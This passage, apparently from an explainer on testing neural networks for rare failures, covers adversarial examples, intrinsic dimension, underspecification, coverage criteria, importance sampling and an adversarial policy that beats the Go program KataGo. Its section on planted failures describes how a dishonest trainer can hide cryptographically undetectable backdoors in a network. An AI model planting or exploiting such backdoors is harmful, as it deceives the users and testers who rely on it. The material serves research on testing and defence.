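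The same design, trained on 50 million points, got every coefficient right. No practical amount of random testing could tell the flawed network from the perfect one, but inspecting the coefficients would. The flaw would be negligible if real inputs were as random as the test points, since 10^-20 is far below any target that engineers set, but it would matter if the operating distribution shifted towards the bad directions.

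Real images do not follow a normal distribution, so the inequality does not apply to them directly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) instead applied it to noisy copies of one real image. They made the copies by adding random noise from a normal distribution to every pixel value, which gives the copies the distribution that the inequality requires.

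Suppose the noise added to each input value has standard deviation 0.1 and the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is 0.23 from the original image. For an image with three input values, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 away, slightly closer than the nearest error. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far as the nearest error.

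Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with several networks trained on two standard sets of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies, then ran a directed search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one picture of a panda, the network misclassified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle. Those copies were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original. The predicted distance to the nearest such error was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

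Black-box testers can measure the error rate under random noise without seeing the weights, and use it to estimate the distance to the nearest failure. The estimate depends on the boundary being nearly flat around the image, and it does not identify which change to the image causes the failure.

### Whether nearby failures are inevitable

Gilmer and colleagues found that the geometry of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, allows errors to be much farther from the digits than an ordinary network's errors are. They were checking whether the sphere result means that no image classifier can be free of nearby failures, a conclusion that some readers had drawn but they had not. They constructed an artificial failure set that contained 1% of the digits but was on average 6.59 away from them. An ordinary network that misread 0.7% of the digits had errors only 1.3 away on average.

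Later researchers measured this gap more systematically. The theorems assume that inputs are so spread out that any set with a non-negligible share of the probability is close to almost all other inputs. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed a way to estimate from samples whether a real set of images has this property. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) summarises their finding that the geometric limit explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. According to the survey *It Is All About Data* (2023), a later method gave an even higher estimate of the achievable distance on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which makes the unexplained part larger.

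In the other direction, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can resist small changes only if most of the data lie in small parts of the input space, and that a stronger version of this condition guarantees that such a classifier exists. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) shows that these parts must be small enough that the volume each class occupies shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Photographs may well satisfy this, since almost every random arrangement of pixels looks like static. The textbook chapter in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the sphere bound probably does not by itself explain adversarial examples in practice.

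Developers may be able to train networks that don't fail on images close to a tested one, but a tester who sees only the right answer on one image cannot tell whether they have succeeded.

### Fewer dimensions than pixels

The covering counts above may be much too high, because real pictures do not fill the 784 dimensions of their pixels. A handwritten seven varies in slant, size, thickness and a few other ways, and these determine nearly all its pixels. A collection's intrinsic dimension is the number of variables needed to describe its pictures. If this number is small, the tester has far fewer cells to cover.

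Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between pictures. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. On a flat surface it quadruples them, and in d dimensions it multiplies them by 2^d. The growth in the number of neighbours therefore reveals d. If T_j is the distance from a picture to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at that picture is

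d ≈ 1 / average of ln(T_k / T_j), taken over j = 1 to k − 1

The estimates below cover four values of k, from 3 to 20. The last column gives the number of cells of side 0.1 if each underlying variable runs from 0 to 1.

| Image set | Values per image | Estimated intrinsic dimension | Cells to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 7 to 13 | 10^7 to 10^13 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 3,072 | 13 to 26 | 10^13 to 10^26 |
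| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 150,528 | 26 to 43 | 10^26 to 10^43 |

The method assumes that pictures are spread evenly within each small neighbourhood, and nobody knows whether natural images are. Pope and colleagues therefore tested the method on dog pictures from an image generator, where they could limit the number of free variables. With 10 free variables, the estimates were about 10.

They also showed that the number of pixels has little effect on how hard a task is to learn. When they enlarged pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side without adding variation, networks needed about the same number of training examples. When they raised the intrinsic dimension but kept the image size fixed, the networks needed more examples.

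The objection is strong for handwritten digits. At the low estimate, a computer running a billion tests a second could finish all 10^7 in a hundredth of a second, and one person labelling a picture every second could finish in about four months without a break. At the high estimate, the labelling would take over 300,000 years. For photographs, the objection fails even at the low estimate, because covering 10^26 cells would take the computer about 3 billion years, and nobody could label that many pictures.

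To build a grid, the tester must also know what the underlying variables are, but the estimate gives only their number. The tester must also be able to produce a picture for any combination of their values. An image generator could supply the pictures, but the tests would then cover only the variations it can produce.

Networks can learn from a few thousand pictures, far fewer than one per cell, and testers can likewise estimate the failure probability without testing every cell. But to rule out a failure in every cell, they need at least one picture from each.

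A low intrinsic dimension measured on one collection of pictures may not hold for the pictures a network receives after distribution shift. Pope and colleagues raised the intrinsic dimension of real pictures by adding random noise in many directions. A scratched lens or a different camera could also introduce variation that was absent from the tests.

Even a slight change of this kind can have a large effect. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet network on photographs with strong random noise and got 57% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 10% on versions of the same noisy photographs saved with ordinary image compression. The compression was not chosen to fool the network, and people can hardly see the difference it makes. In their example, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

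Training a network to withstand small changes does not necessarily protect it from larger ones. Ford and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained on deliberately altered pictures. It handled small alterations better than an ordinary network did, but under the most severe contrast change it got 55% right, compared with about 85% for the ordinary network.

### Failures that someone has planted

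The failures described so far all arose by accident, but a dishonest developer could also plant some on purpose and keep secret how to trigger them. Researchers call this a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The bank checks the network's accuracy on past applications and finds nothing wrong. The company then sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits in their application so that the network always approves it.

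Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in a network, whatever the training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Anyone with the backdoor's secret key can slightly change any input to get the output they want, but without the key, no efficient black-box tester can find even one input on which the network differs from the honest version. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Examples of altered inputs from past attacks do not help the tester produce new ones.

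The theorem is consistent with the statistics of field trials. The planted failures have a negligible probability under the operating distribution, so a trial would estimate the failure probability correctly. That estimate no longer applies once someone with the key chooses the inputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved stronger results for two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer that starts from random weights. No efficient tester can detect the planted failures in these networks, even with all the weights and the training data. Each result depends on a different assumption. One is that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other is that no one can efficiently solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting a faint pattern involving a few variables in noisy data. Sparse PCA is closely tied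 to the problem of finding a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm for attacking certain problems on structured lattices. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these lattices have special algebraic properties that make encryption more efficient. The algorithm does not appear to threaten the lattice assumption behind the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, which concerns arbitrary integer lattices that need not have such structure. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, reports in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and that some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind them.

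The other two assumptions do not depend on lattices, so the November results do not refute any of the three. All three remain unproven. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, which is still an open question.

The black-box theorem applies to a trainer who sets out to deceive and controls the finished network. It gives no reason to think that honest training produces equally well-hidden failures. Not every attacker has this power either. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that failures planted only through the labels of training examples cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection.

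Users can also reduce the danger without finding the planted failures. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a defence that averages the network's outputs over many randomly altered copies of each input. Averaging imposes a Lipschitz bound that the original network may not have. The output then changes slowly from one input to the next, so a small alteration can no longer reverse the answer. Averaging over larger alterations protects against larger attacks but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who can alter the input by more than the averaging distance can still reverse the answer.

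### Reading a few of the weights

Some properties of a network can be easier to check by sampling its weights than by sampling its inputs, although this is no longer black-box testing. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (Czumaj and Sohler, 2025) studies networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Its main question is whether a network outputs 0 for every input, like an alarm that never goes off.

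Deciding exactly whether a network always answers 0 is NP-hard even with one hidden layer, so an efficient method would also solve a large class of problems that most computer scientists consider intractable. Czumaj and Sohler therefore relaxed the question. They call a network (ε, δ)-far from always answering 0 if no change to a fraction ε of its weights makes it answer 0 on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. Their tester accepts networks that always answer 0 and rejects networks that are (ε, δ)-far from doing so, with a small probability λ of a wrong verdict in either case.

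The tester picks some input values and hidden units at random and reads only the weights that connect them. It then checks whether this small network, with its threshold adjusted, ever answers 1. The number of weights it reads is proportional to

ln²(1/(ελ)) / ε^6

The formula does not include the size of the network, but the number it gives can still be large. With ε at 10% and λ at 5%, it is 28 million times a constant, and halving ε multiplies it by more than 64.

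They extended the method to networks with several outputs and a fixed number of layers, and to functions that give the same answer to every input except the one made up entirely of zeros. The question is also closely related to whether two networks always agree, because they agree on every input exactly when a network computing their difference always outputs 0. Testers would like to know whether an old release and a new one always agree.

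Reading a network's weights can be far quicker than trying inputs. Czumaj and Sohler constructed networks that their weight-reading tester recognises as far from always outputting 0. With random inputs, the number of tests needed to see a single 1 grows exponentially with the number of values in each input.

The guarantee is weak, though, because a network that sometimes answers 1 but is close to always answering 0 may pass or fail. Passing therefore does not show that the network never answers 1. They also proved that, unless ε is very small, every network with one hidden layer is close either to always answering 0 or to answering 1 on every input except all zeros. For a network that takes 784 black-or-white pixels as input, changing less than a fifth of the weights is enough to bring it to within 1% of one of these two functions. To distinguish networks more finely, a tester must choose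 a smaller ε and read many more weights.

The fraction δ also treats all inputs as equally likely, so for images it mostly measures behaviour on random noise. Czumaj and Sohler considered a version in which the inputs follow an unknown distribution, as they do in real use, and the tester can draw samples from it. They proved that even checking whether a network always answers 0 then requires a number of queries that grows almost in proportion to the number of input values.

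## Laboratory experiments on networks that passed their tests

Two networks can have the same failure rate but fail on different inputs, like the two digit readers that each misread one picture in 10,000. Engineers can produce such a pair unintentionally by training the same network twice. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Training with a new seed produces a network with different weights, even when the examples are the same.

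### Same training, same score, different behaviour

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how much difference the random seed makes. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that perform about equally well on held-out data. Held-out data are examples that engineers set aside at random before training, so they come from the same source as the training examples.

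For example, suppose a network scores a photograph for "ship" by calculating a × s + b × w, where s is 1 if the picture contains a hull and w is 1 if it contains water. Every ship in the collection is afloat and no other picture contains water, so s and w are always equal. Any weights a and b that add up to 1 fit the training examples perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The held-out photographs come from the same collection, so all three networks classify those perfectly too. For a ship in dry dock, s is 1 and w is 0, and the three scores are 1, 0 and 0.5. The developers wanted the first network, but no picture in the ordinary test distinguishes it from the other two.

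D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also made 30 copies of a larger network, BiT, which started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the random choices of the last training stage. They then stress-tested the copies on heavily distorted versions of the photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

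| Test | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Nearly all the ResNet-50 copies scored within a quarter of a percentage point of the average on ordinary photographs, but their scores on pixelated photographs were spread more than 20 times as widely. If those scores follow a bell curve, most are between 15% and 25%.

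The copies' ordinary scores correlated only weakly with their scores on the distorted pictures, and the data were compatible with no correlation at all. Success on one kind of distortion did not reliably predict success on another either, so a developer who picked the copy that did best on pixelated pictures could not count on it to do well on low-contrast ones.

Even on ordinary photographs, the copies failed on different inputs. On average, two ResNet-50 copies with nearly the same accuracy gave different answers for 16% of the ImageNet pictures, and at least one copy must be wrong on each of those pictures. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51%.

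These results are weak evidence of how serious the problem is for a particular product. The distortions were the harshest in the benchmark, and nobody would rely on a classifier that gets 20% right. On ObjectNet, which is closer to what a camera might record, the ResNet-50 copies differed by only a few tenths of a point. D'Amour and colleagues showed that this spread was larger than chance would produce, whereas the spread on ordinary photographs was not. The ordinary test had also correctly estimated the failure rate for the conditions it sampled.

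### Eyes and skin

The same team repeated the experiment on two medical classifiers designed for real use. One detects eye disease caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The team trained ten copies of it that differed only in the random starting weights of the last stage, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

They scored each copy by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a randomly chosen healthy one. The scores varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Some extra variation is expected because there were only 287 pictures from the new camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different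 calibration on the new one. Calibration is how well a stated probability of disease matches the share of patients who have it. If a clinic bought a new camera, one copy's probabilities could still be usable and the other's not, and the clinic could not have known from the original test which copy it had.

The other classifier identifies skin conditions. Across ten copies, accuracy varied more within some skin types than it did overall, but the evidence here is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues tested four skin types against chance, and only the result for type IV, with 798 cases, was statistically significant (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time. The researchers call the analysis exploratory.

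Underspecification differs from a more familiar problem, in which the training data give every copy the same flaw. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. Retraining it with another seed would not help, because the ink does predict cancer in the training pictures. When the cause is underspecification, one of the copies may be good, and a developer can look for it with stress tests aimed at the conditions of use, but only the conditions the developer has thought of. Retraining for a new release also produces another copy, so an unchanged score on the old test is weak evidence that the new release will behave like the old one outside that test.

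### A Go program with a hidden weakness

The stress tests above were fixed collections of pictures. Go researchers went further and trained a program to look for failures.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program. It learned by playing against itself, using computing equal to more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from those suggestions. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

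In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. Each opponent learned only from its own moves, starting against early, weak versions of KataGo and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but they did not use its weights, so this was close to black-box testing.

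Their first opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after 20 processor-days of training. It got KataGo to pass too early and lose under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that blocked such passes, and the opponent lost all 1,000 games. They trained a new opponent against the patched program.

Training the new adversary took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of what KataGo's training had used. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits per move. Without the patch, KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

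The opponent that beats KataGo is bad enough at Go that human amateurs beat it. It wins by building a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds with a ring, and then surrounding that ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Its estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

People can use the trick too. The researchers' project page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes it as simple enough for an amateur to replicate. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players used the trick to beat four more leading programs.

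Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo for about three years by then, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

### Attempts to repair the program

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. The repair had passed the obvious test, which is to replay the known attack. Wang and colleagues then trained their opponent for another 1,155 processor-days against the new network, and it won 47% of games with a slightly different version of the trick when the network used 4,096 visits.

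*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of three kinds of repair. The first was later KataGo networks, which had trained on more such positions. The second was a copy of KataGo put through nine rounds in which an attacker found a weakness and the copy then trained against it. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's type was to blame. The researchers trained a new opponent against each of the three. The win rate at 65,536 visits for the December 2023 network comes from the *Adversarial policies in Go* page.

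| Program | Repair | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on positions with the trick | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More training of the same kind | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Research copy | Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% at 65,536 visits |
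| Transformer program | Different type of network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The repairs did make attacks harder. One new opponent beat the copy from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits, but a later version of that opponent won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Nearly all the successful attacks were variants of the same trick, yet a network that had trained against one variant could still lose to the next. A human sees little difference between the variants and defends against them equally easily. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough variety of attacks might work. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them.

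The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo has continued training since. In July 2026 it played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player. Shin lost the first and won the other two, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), the same newspaper's report on the second game, calls it the first official win over KataGo by a professional and notes that Shin had a two-stone head start. Shin won that game by 4.5 points after 290 moves and the third by 11.5 points. These margins look like those of ordinary, hard-fought games, without the sudden loss of a huge group. The match therefore suggests that KataGo is still stronger than any human on equal terms, but it doesn't show whether the trick works on its latest networks.

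### Searching for failures and normal use

These win rates, including the 97%, do not estimate how often KataGo loses in normal use, because the researchers chose the inputs after a search that took thousands of processor-days. Ordinary players do not run such searches, and before 2022 they hardly ever produced the positions that defeat KataGo. A field trial among them would have correctly found a very low failure rate.

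It would have stayed correct only as long as people kept playing as before. Once the games were public, players who had never trained a network could repeat the trick, and some online players found new versions of it. This changed the operating distribution, even though KataGo's old weights stayed the same.

How much this matters for another network depends largely on whether anyone gains from its failures. The objection mostly holds for a mail-sorting machine, because nobody gains when it misreads a postcode. But spammers gain when a filter fails, and fraudulent loan applicants gain when a credit model does. Inputs from people searching for failures are therefore part of these networks' operating distribution, and a trial that leaves them out is not representative.

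A successful attack is more informative when it is surprising. Directed searches can find errors close to most inputs of an ordinary image network, so one more altered photograph reveals little about the network it fools. The Go result reveals more, because the attacker could make only legal moves and the program had trained only on games against an opponent trying to win. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and only experiments in other fields can settle that.

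### Counting the neurons that tests activate

KataGo's self-play rarely reached the positions that defeat it. Coverage criteria are meant to reveal gaps like this in a test. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced the first one for neural networks, neuron coverage, which is the share of a network's neurons, or internal units, that at least one test covers. In the simplest definition, given by *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), a test covers a neuron if it makes the neuron's value positive.

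Consider a network with two neurons that should sound an alarm when a temperature is more than 3 degrees from its target. The input x is the difference from the target, and the neurons calculate

h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x)

The alarm sounds if h₁ + h₂ is above 3, which is correct. Suppose training has produced a faulty weight, and the network uses h₁ + 0.5 × h₂ instead. A tester tries x = 10, which activates the first neuron and gives 10, so the alarm sounds. The tester then tries x = −10, which activates the second and gives 5, so it sounds again. Both answers are right and coverage is 100%. But at x = −5 the sum is 2.5 and the alarm wrongly stays silent, as it does for every temperature from just over 3 to 6 degrees too low.

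A finer measure would reveal this fault. Testers can record the range of values each neuron takes during training, divide it into k equal sections, and require a test in every section. If h₂ ran from 0 to 10 in training and k is 10, at least one test must put h₂ between 4 and 5, and any such test exposes the error.

The finer measure still counts each neuron's sections separately. A network with 1,000 neurons has 10,000 sections, ten for each neuron. One test can cover one section of every neuron, so in principle as few as ten tests could cover them all. But the neurons' sections can combine in up to 10^1000 ways, and a failure may depend on the combination.

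The case for coverage rests mainly on an analogy with ordinary code, where a test that runs more statements is more likely to find a problem. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still makes this analogy. It is partly sound, because tests that never activate a neuron cannot reveal a fault in the weights leading out of it. The 10,000 test digits of MNIST covered only 58%, 76% and 84% of the neurons in the three networks that *DeepXplore* examined. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) present a tool that calculates several coverage measures to help engineers judge whether testing is adequate. That use assumes that tests with higher coverage leave fewer faults behind, which the analogy alone does not establish.

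### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Early experiments gave little support to this assumption. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports the finding stated in its title. Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) generated altered pictures designed to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects and contained pictures that looked less natural.

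*Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (Duan, Che and Yang, 2026) reports a newer comparison. Its tool, BayesWarp, generates test pictures without trying to raise coverage. It starts from a picture that the network classifies correctly and uses the network's internal workings to find the regions that most influence the answer. It then changes the brightness of patches within those regions. After each change, a statistical model predicts which further changes would move the network's confidence from the original class to a chosen alternative, and how uncertain each prediction is. The tool tries the change with the highest sum of predicted effect and uncertainty, so it also explores changes whose effects are uncertain. When it reaches its limit on tries for one alternative class, it moves on to the next.

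Duan and colleagues ran BayesWarp on six image classifiers, with 100 starting pictures for each data set and 10,000 changes per picture. They could compare it with ADAPT, a tool that tries to activate new neurons, on four of the classifiers. The figures below are for the version of BayesWarp that finds influential regions of a picture by averaging over noisy copies of it.

| Classifier (data set) | ADAPT: failures | ADAPT: neuron coverage | BayesWarp: failures | BayesWarp: neuron coverage |
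|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4 (MNIST) | 1,819 | 74.6% | 3,190 | 59.8% |
| LeNet-5 (MNIST) | 1,544 | 73.8% | 3,829 | 59.5% |
| VGG19 (ImageNet) | 3,937 | 52.6% | 5,754 | 41.9% |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet) | 2,843 | 37.9% | 5,604 | 29.7% |

BayesWarp found about 1.5 to 2.5 times as many failures as the other tool while covering fewer neurons. High neuron coverage is therefore a poor guide to how many failures a set of tests will find, though this comparison does not show that low coverage helps, because the two tools also differ in many other ways.

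Duan and colleagues count a failure whenever the network's answer to an altered picture differs from its answer to the starting picture. Nobody checked whether the altered picture still showed the same thing, so some of these failures may not be mistakes. The researchers used a separate network to measure how similar the altered pictures were to the originals. By that measure, 71% of the pictures counted as failures for BayesWarp and 32% of those for ADAPT stayed highly similar, so the comparison would probably favour BayesWarp even more if people had checked the labels.

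Duan and colleagues replaced the statistical model with random choices to measure how much it contributes. On all six classifiers, the random version found 5.0% as many failures as the full tool, to the last printed digit. Separate measurements are unlikely to agree so closely, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the reported size of the model's contribution.

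### Whether a measure can tell a tester when to stop

None of these measures can rule out a fault. The alarm network reaches full coverage after two tests with its fault intact. Different measures can also rank the same testing tools in opposite orders. On LeNet-4, plain neuron coverage is 75% for ADAPT and 60% for BayesWarp. A measure that counts only the neurons that matter most to the decision gives ADAPT 17% and BayesWarp 37%. Duan and colleagues point out that this measure partly favours BayesWarp, their own tool, because the measure and the tool use similar calculations of what influences the answer. A tester who used ADAPT and required 70% coverage would stop under the first measure and continue under the second.

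Coverage also doesn't reflect how often an input occurs in real use, so a coverage figure can't be converted into a failure probability. The rule of three does give a stopping point for testing, but neither pictures that a tool has altered to cause failures nor failure searches in driving simulators can count towards it.

Testers who stop when a search finds no more failures may miss some that remain. BayesWarp found no failure for about half of its starting digits on the two MNIST networks after 10,000 changes to each digit. Those digits may be safe, or it may take a different kind of change to make the networks fail. KataGo's developers were in a similar position in May 2023, when the only known attack had stopped working. Finding the next one took another 1,155 processor-days.

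## Simulated searches for rare failures

Testers can use failures they provoke to estimate a failure probability if they know how much more likely the search made each failure, as they do in a simulator. For example, if pedestrians step into a simulated road a thousand times as often as in real traffic, testers can count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash.

### The cost of plain simulation

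The simplest method imitates a field trial. The tester writes down a scenario distribution, which is a model of the operating distribution, draws N situations from it at random, and divides the number of failures by N. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo sampling. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, gives the typical relative error of the result as

√((1 − p) / (N × p))

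where p is the true failure probability. When p is small, this is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures. An error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, and if p is 10^-6, seeing that many takes about 100 million runs. The formula does not contain the number of dimensions, so plain sampling works as well with a thousand input values as with two.

Whether 100 million runs is too many depends on what a run costs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a driverless truck at about 47 seconds a run, on computers that rent for $1.20 an hour. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine 150 years. Thousands of machines could share the work for a total of about $1.6 million, which a vehicle maker could afford. But that covers only one type of traffic situation and one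 release. At a failure probability of 10^-9, the runs would cost $1.6 billion.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are more common. Let Q(x) be the probability of scenario x in real use and R(x) its probability under the proposal. Each failure then counts with a weight of Q(x)/R(x), and the estimate is

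(1/N) × Σ Q(x)/R(x), where the sum runs over the runs that failed.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average, as long as R(x) is above zero for every scenario that can fail. One run produces scenario x with probability R(x) and, if x is a failure, contributes Q(x)/R(x). The product of the two is Q(x), and the sum of Q(x) over all failing scenarios is p by definition.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one scene in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in 1% of those scenes and never fails otherwise, so p is 10^-6. The tester draws half the runs from ordinary traffic and half from scenes in which a pedestrian steps out. Such scenes are now about 5,000 times as common as in reality, so each has a weight of 0.0002. In 20,000 runs, the car will fail about 100 times. The estimate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or 10^-6. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs for the same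 accuracy.

Now suppose the car also hits ladders lying in the road, once in a million scenes, and the testers didn't think of ladders. The true failure probability is then 2 × 10^-6. Ladders turn up only in the ordinary half of the runs, where the weight is 2, and the chance of seeing a ladder collision in 20,000 runs is about 1%. So about 99 testers in 100 would report roughly 10^-6, half the true figure, with a small margin of error. The other one would report about 10^-4, 50 times too high. Over many testers, the estimates would average to the true probability.

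Without the ordinary half, the ladders would never have appeared. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture, and it also caps the weights. If a fraction a of the runs comes from the guided search and the rest from ordinary use, no weight can exceed 1/(1 − a). *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses this cap to prove an upper bound on the failure probability. The bound holds at a stated confidence after a finite number of runs, as the rule of three does for a plain trial without failures.

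A test of the weighted method used a simulated quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors, whose state has 12 dimensions. With a million runs each, the weighted method put an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, and plain sampling put it at 1.43%. The true probability was about 1.37%. The gain was small partly because the search region, estimated with a statistical model from earlier runs, missed some failures, and partly because failures were common enough for plain sampling to do well.

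### How many dimensions spoil the weights

Driving and flying scenarios easily reach hundreds of dimensions, because a sensor can be slightly wrong at every moment. If the dimensions are independent, a scenario's weight is the product of one weight per dimension, so small mismatches compound.

The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the mean squared weight, which is 1 when the proposal equals the real distribution. If a mismatch in each dimension multiplies it by 1.1, a hundred dimensions multiply it by 1.1^100, or about 13,800. For a value that follows a bell curve, moving the centre by less than a third of a standard deviation is enough to produce the factor of 1.1. If the hundred dimensions have nothing to do with the failure, the tester needs about 13,800 times as many runs, which more than cancels the 5,000-fold saving in the pedestrian example.

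Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, looked for proposals that still work in many dimensions. They used the cross-entropy method, a common way to learn a proposal. Each round runs 10,000 simulations, keeps the 2,000 that came closest to failing, and fits a mixture of eight Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to them. The next round draws its scenarios from that mixture. The fitting is difficult in 200 dimensions, because fully describing the shape of one distribution takes 20,100 numbers and there are only 2,000 scenarios to learn all eight from.

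Their low-rank proposals let each cloud stretch in only eight directions, which the fitting procedure chooses, and treat all other directions alike. Describing each cloud this way takes about 1,600 numbers. The method should work if failures depend on a few combinations of the inputs. The table shows how far the average estimate was from the true failure probability over 50 repetitions.

| Simulated system | Dimensions | True failure probability | Error, full description | Error, low-rank |
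|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test formula | 40 | 0.00096 | −99.7% | −2.4% |
| Test formula | 60 | 0.00093 | −99.9% | +0.1% |
| Vibrating spring | 100 | 0.00096 | −99.9% | −1.2% |
| Vibrating spring | 200 | 0.00094 | −99.9% | +0.4% |
| F-16 pulling out of a dive | 202 | 0.00061 | −99.9% | −49% |

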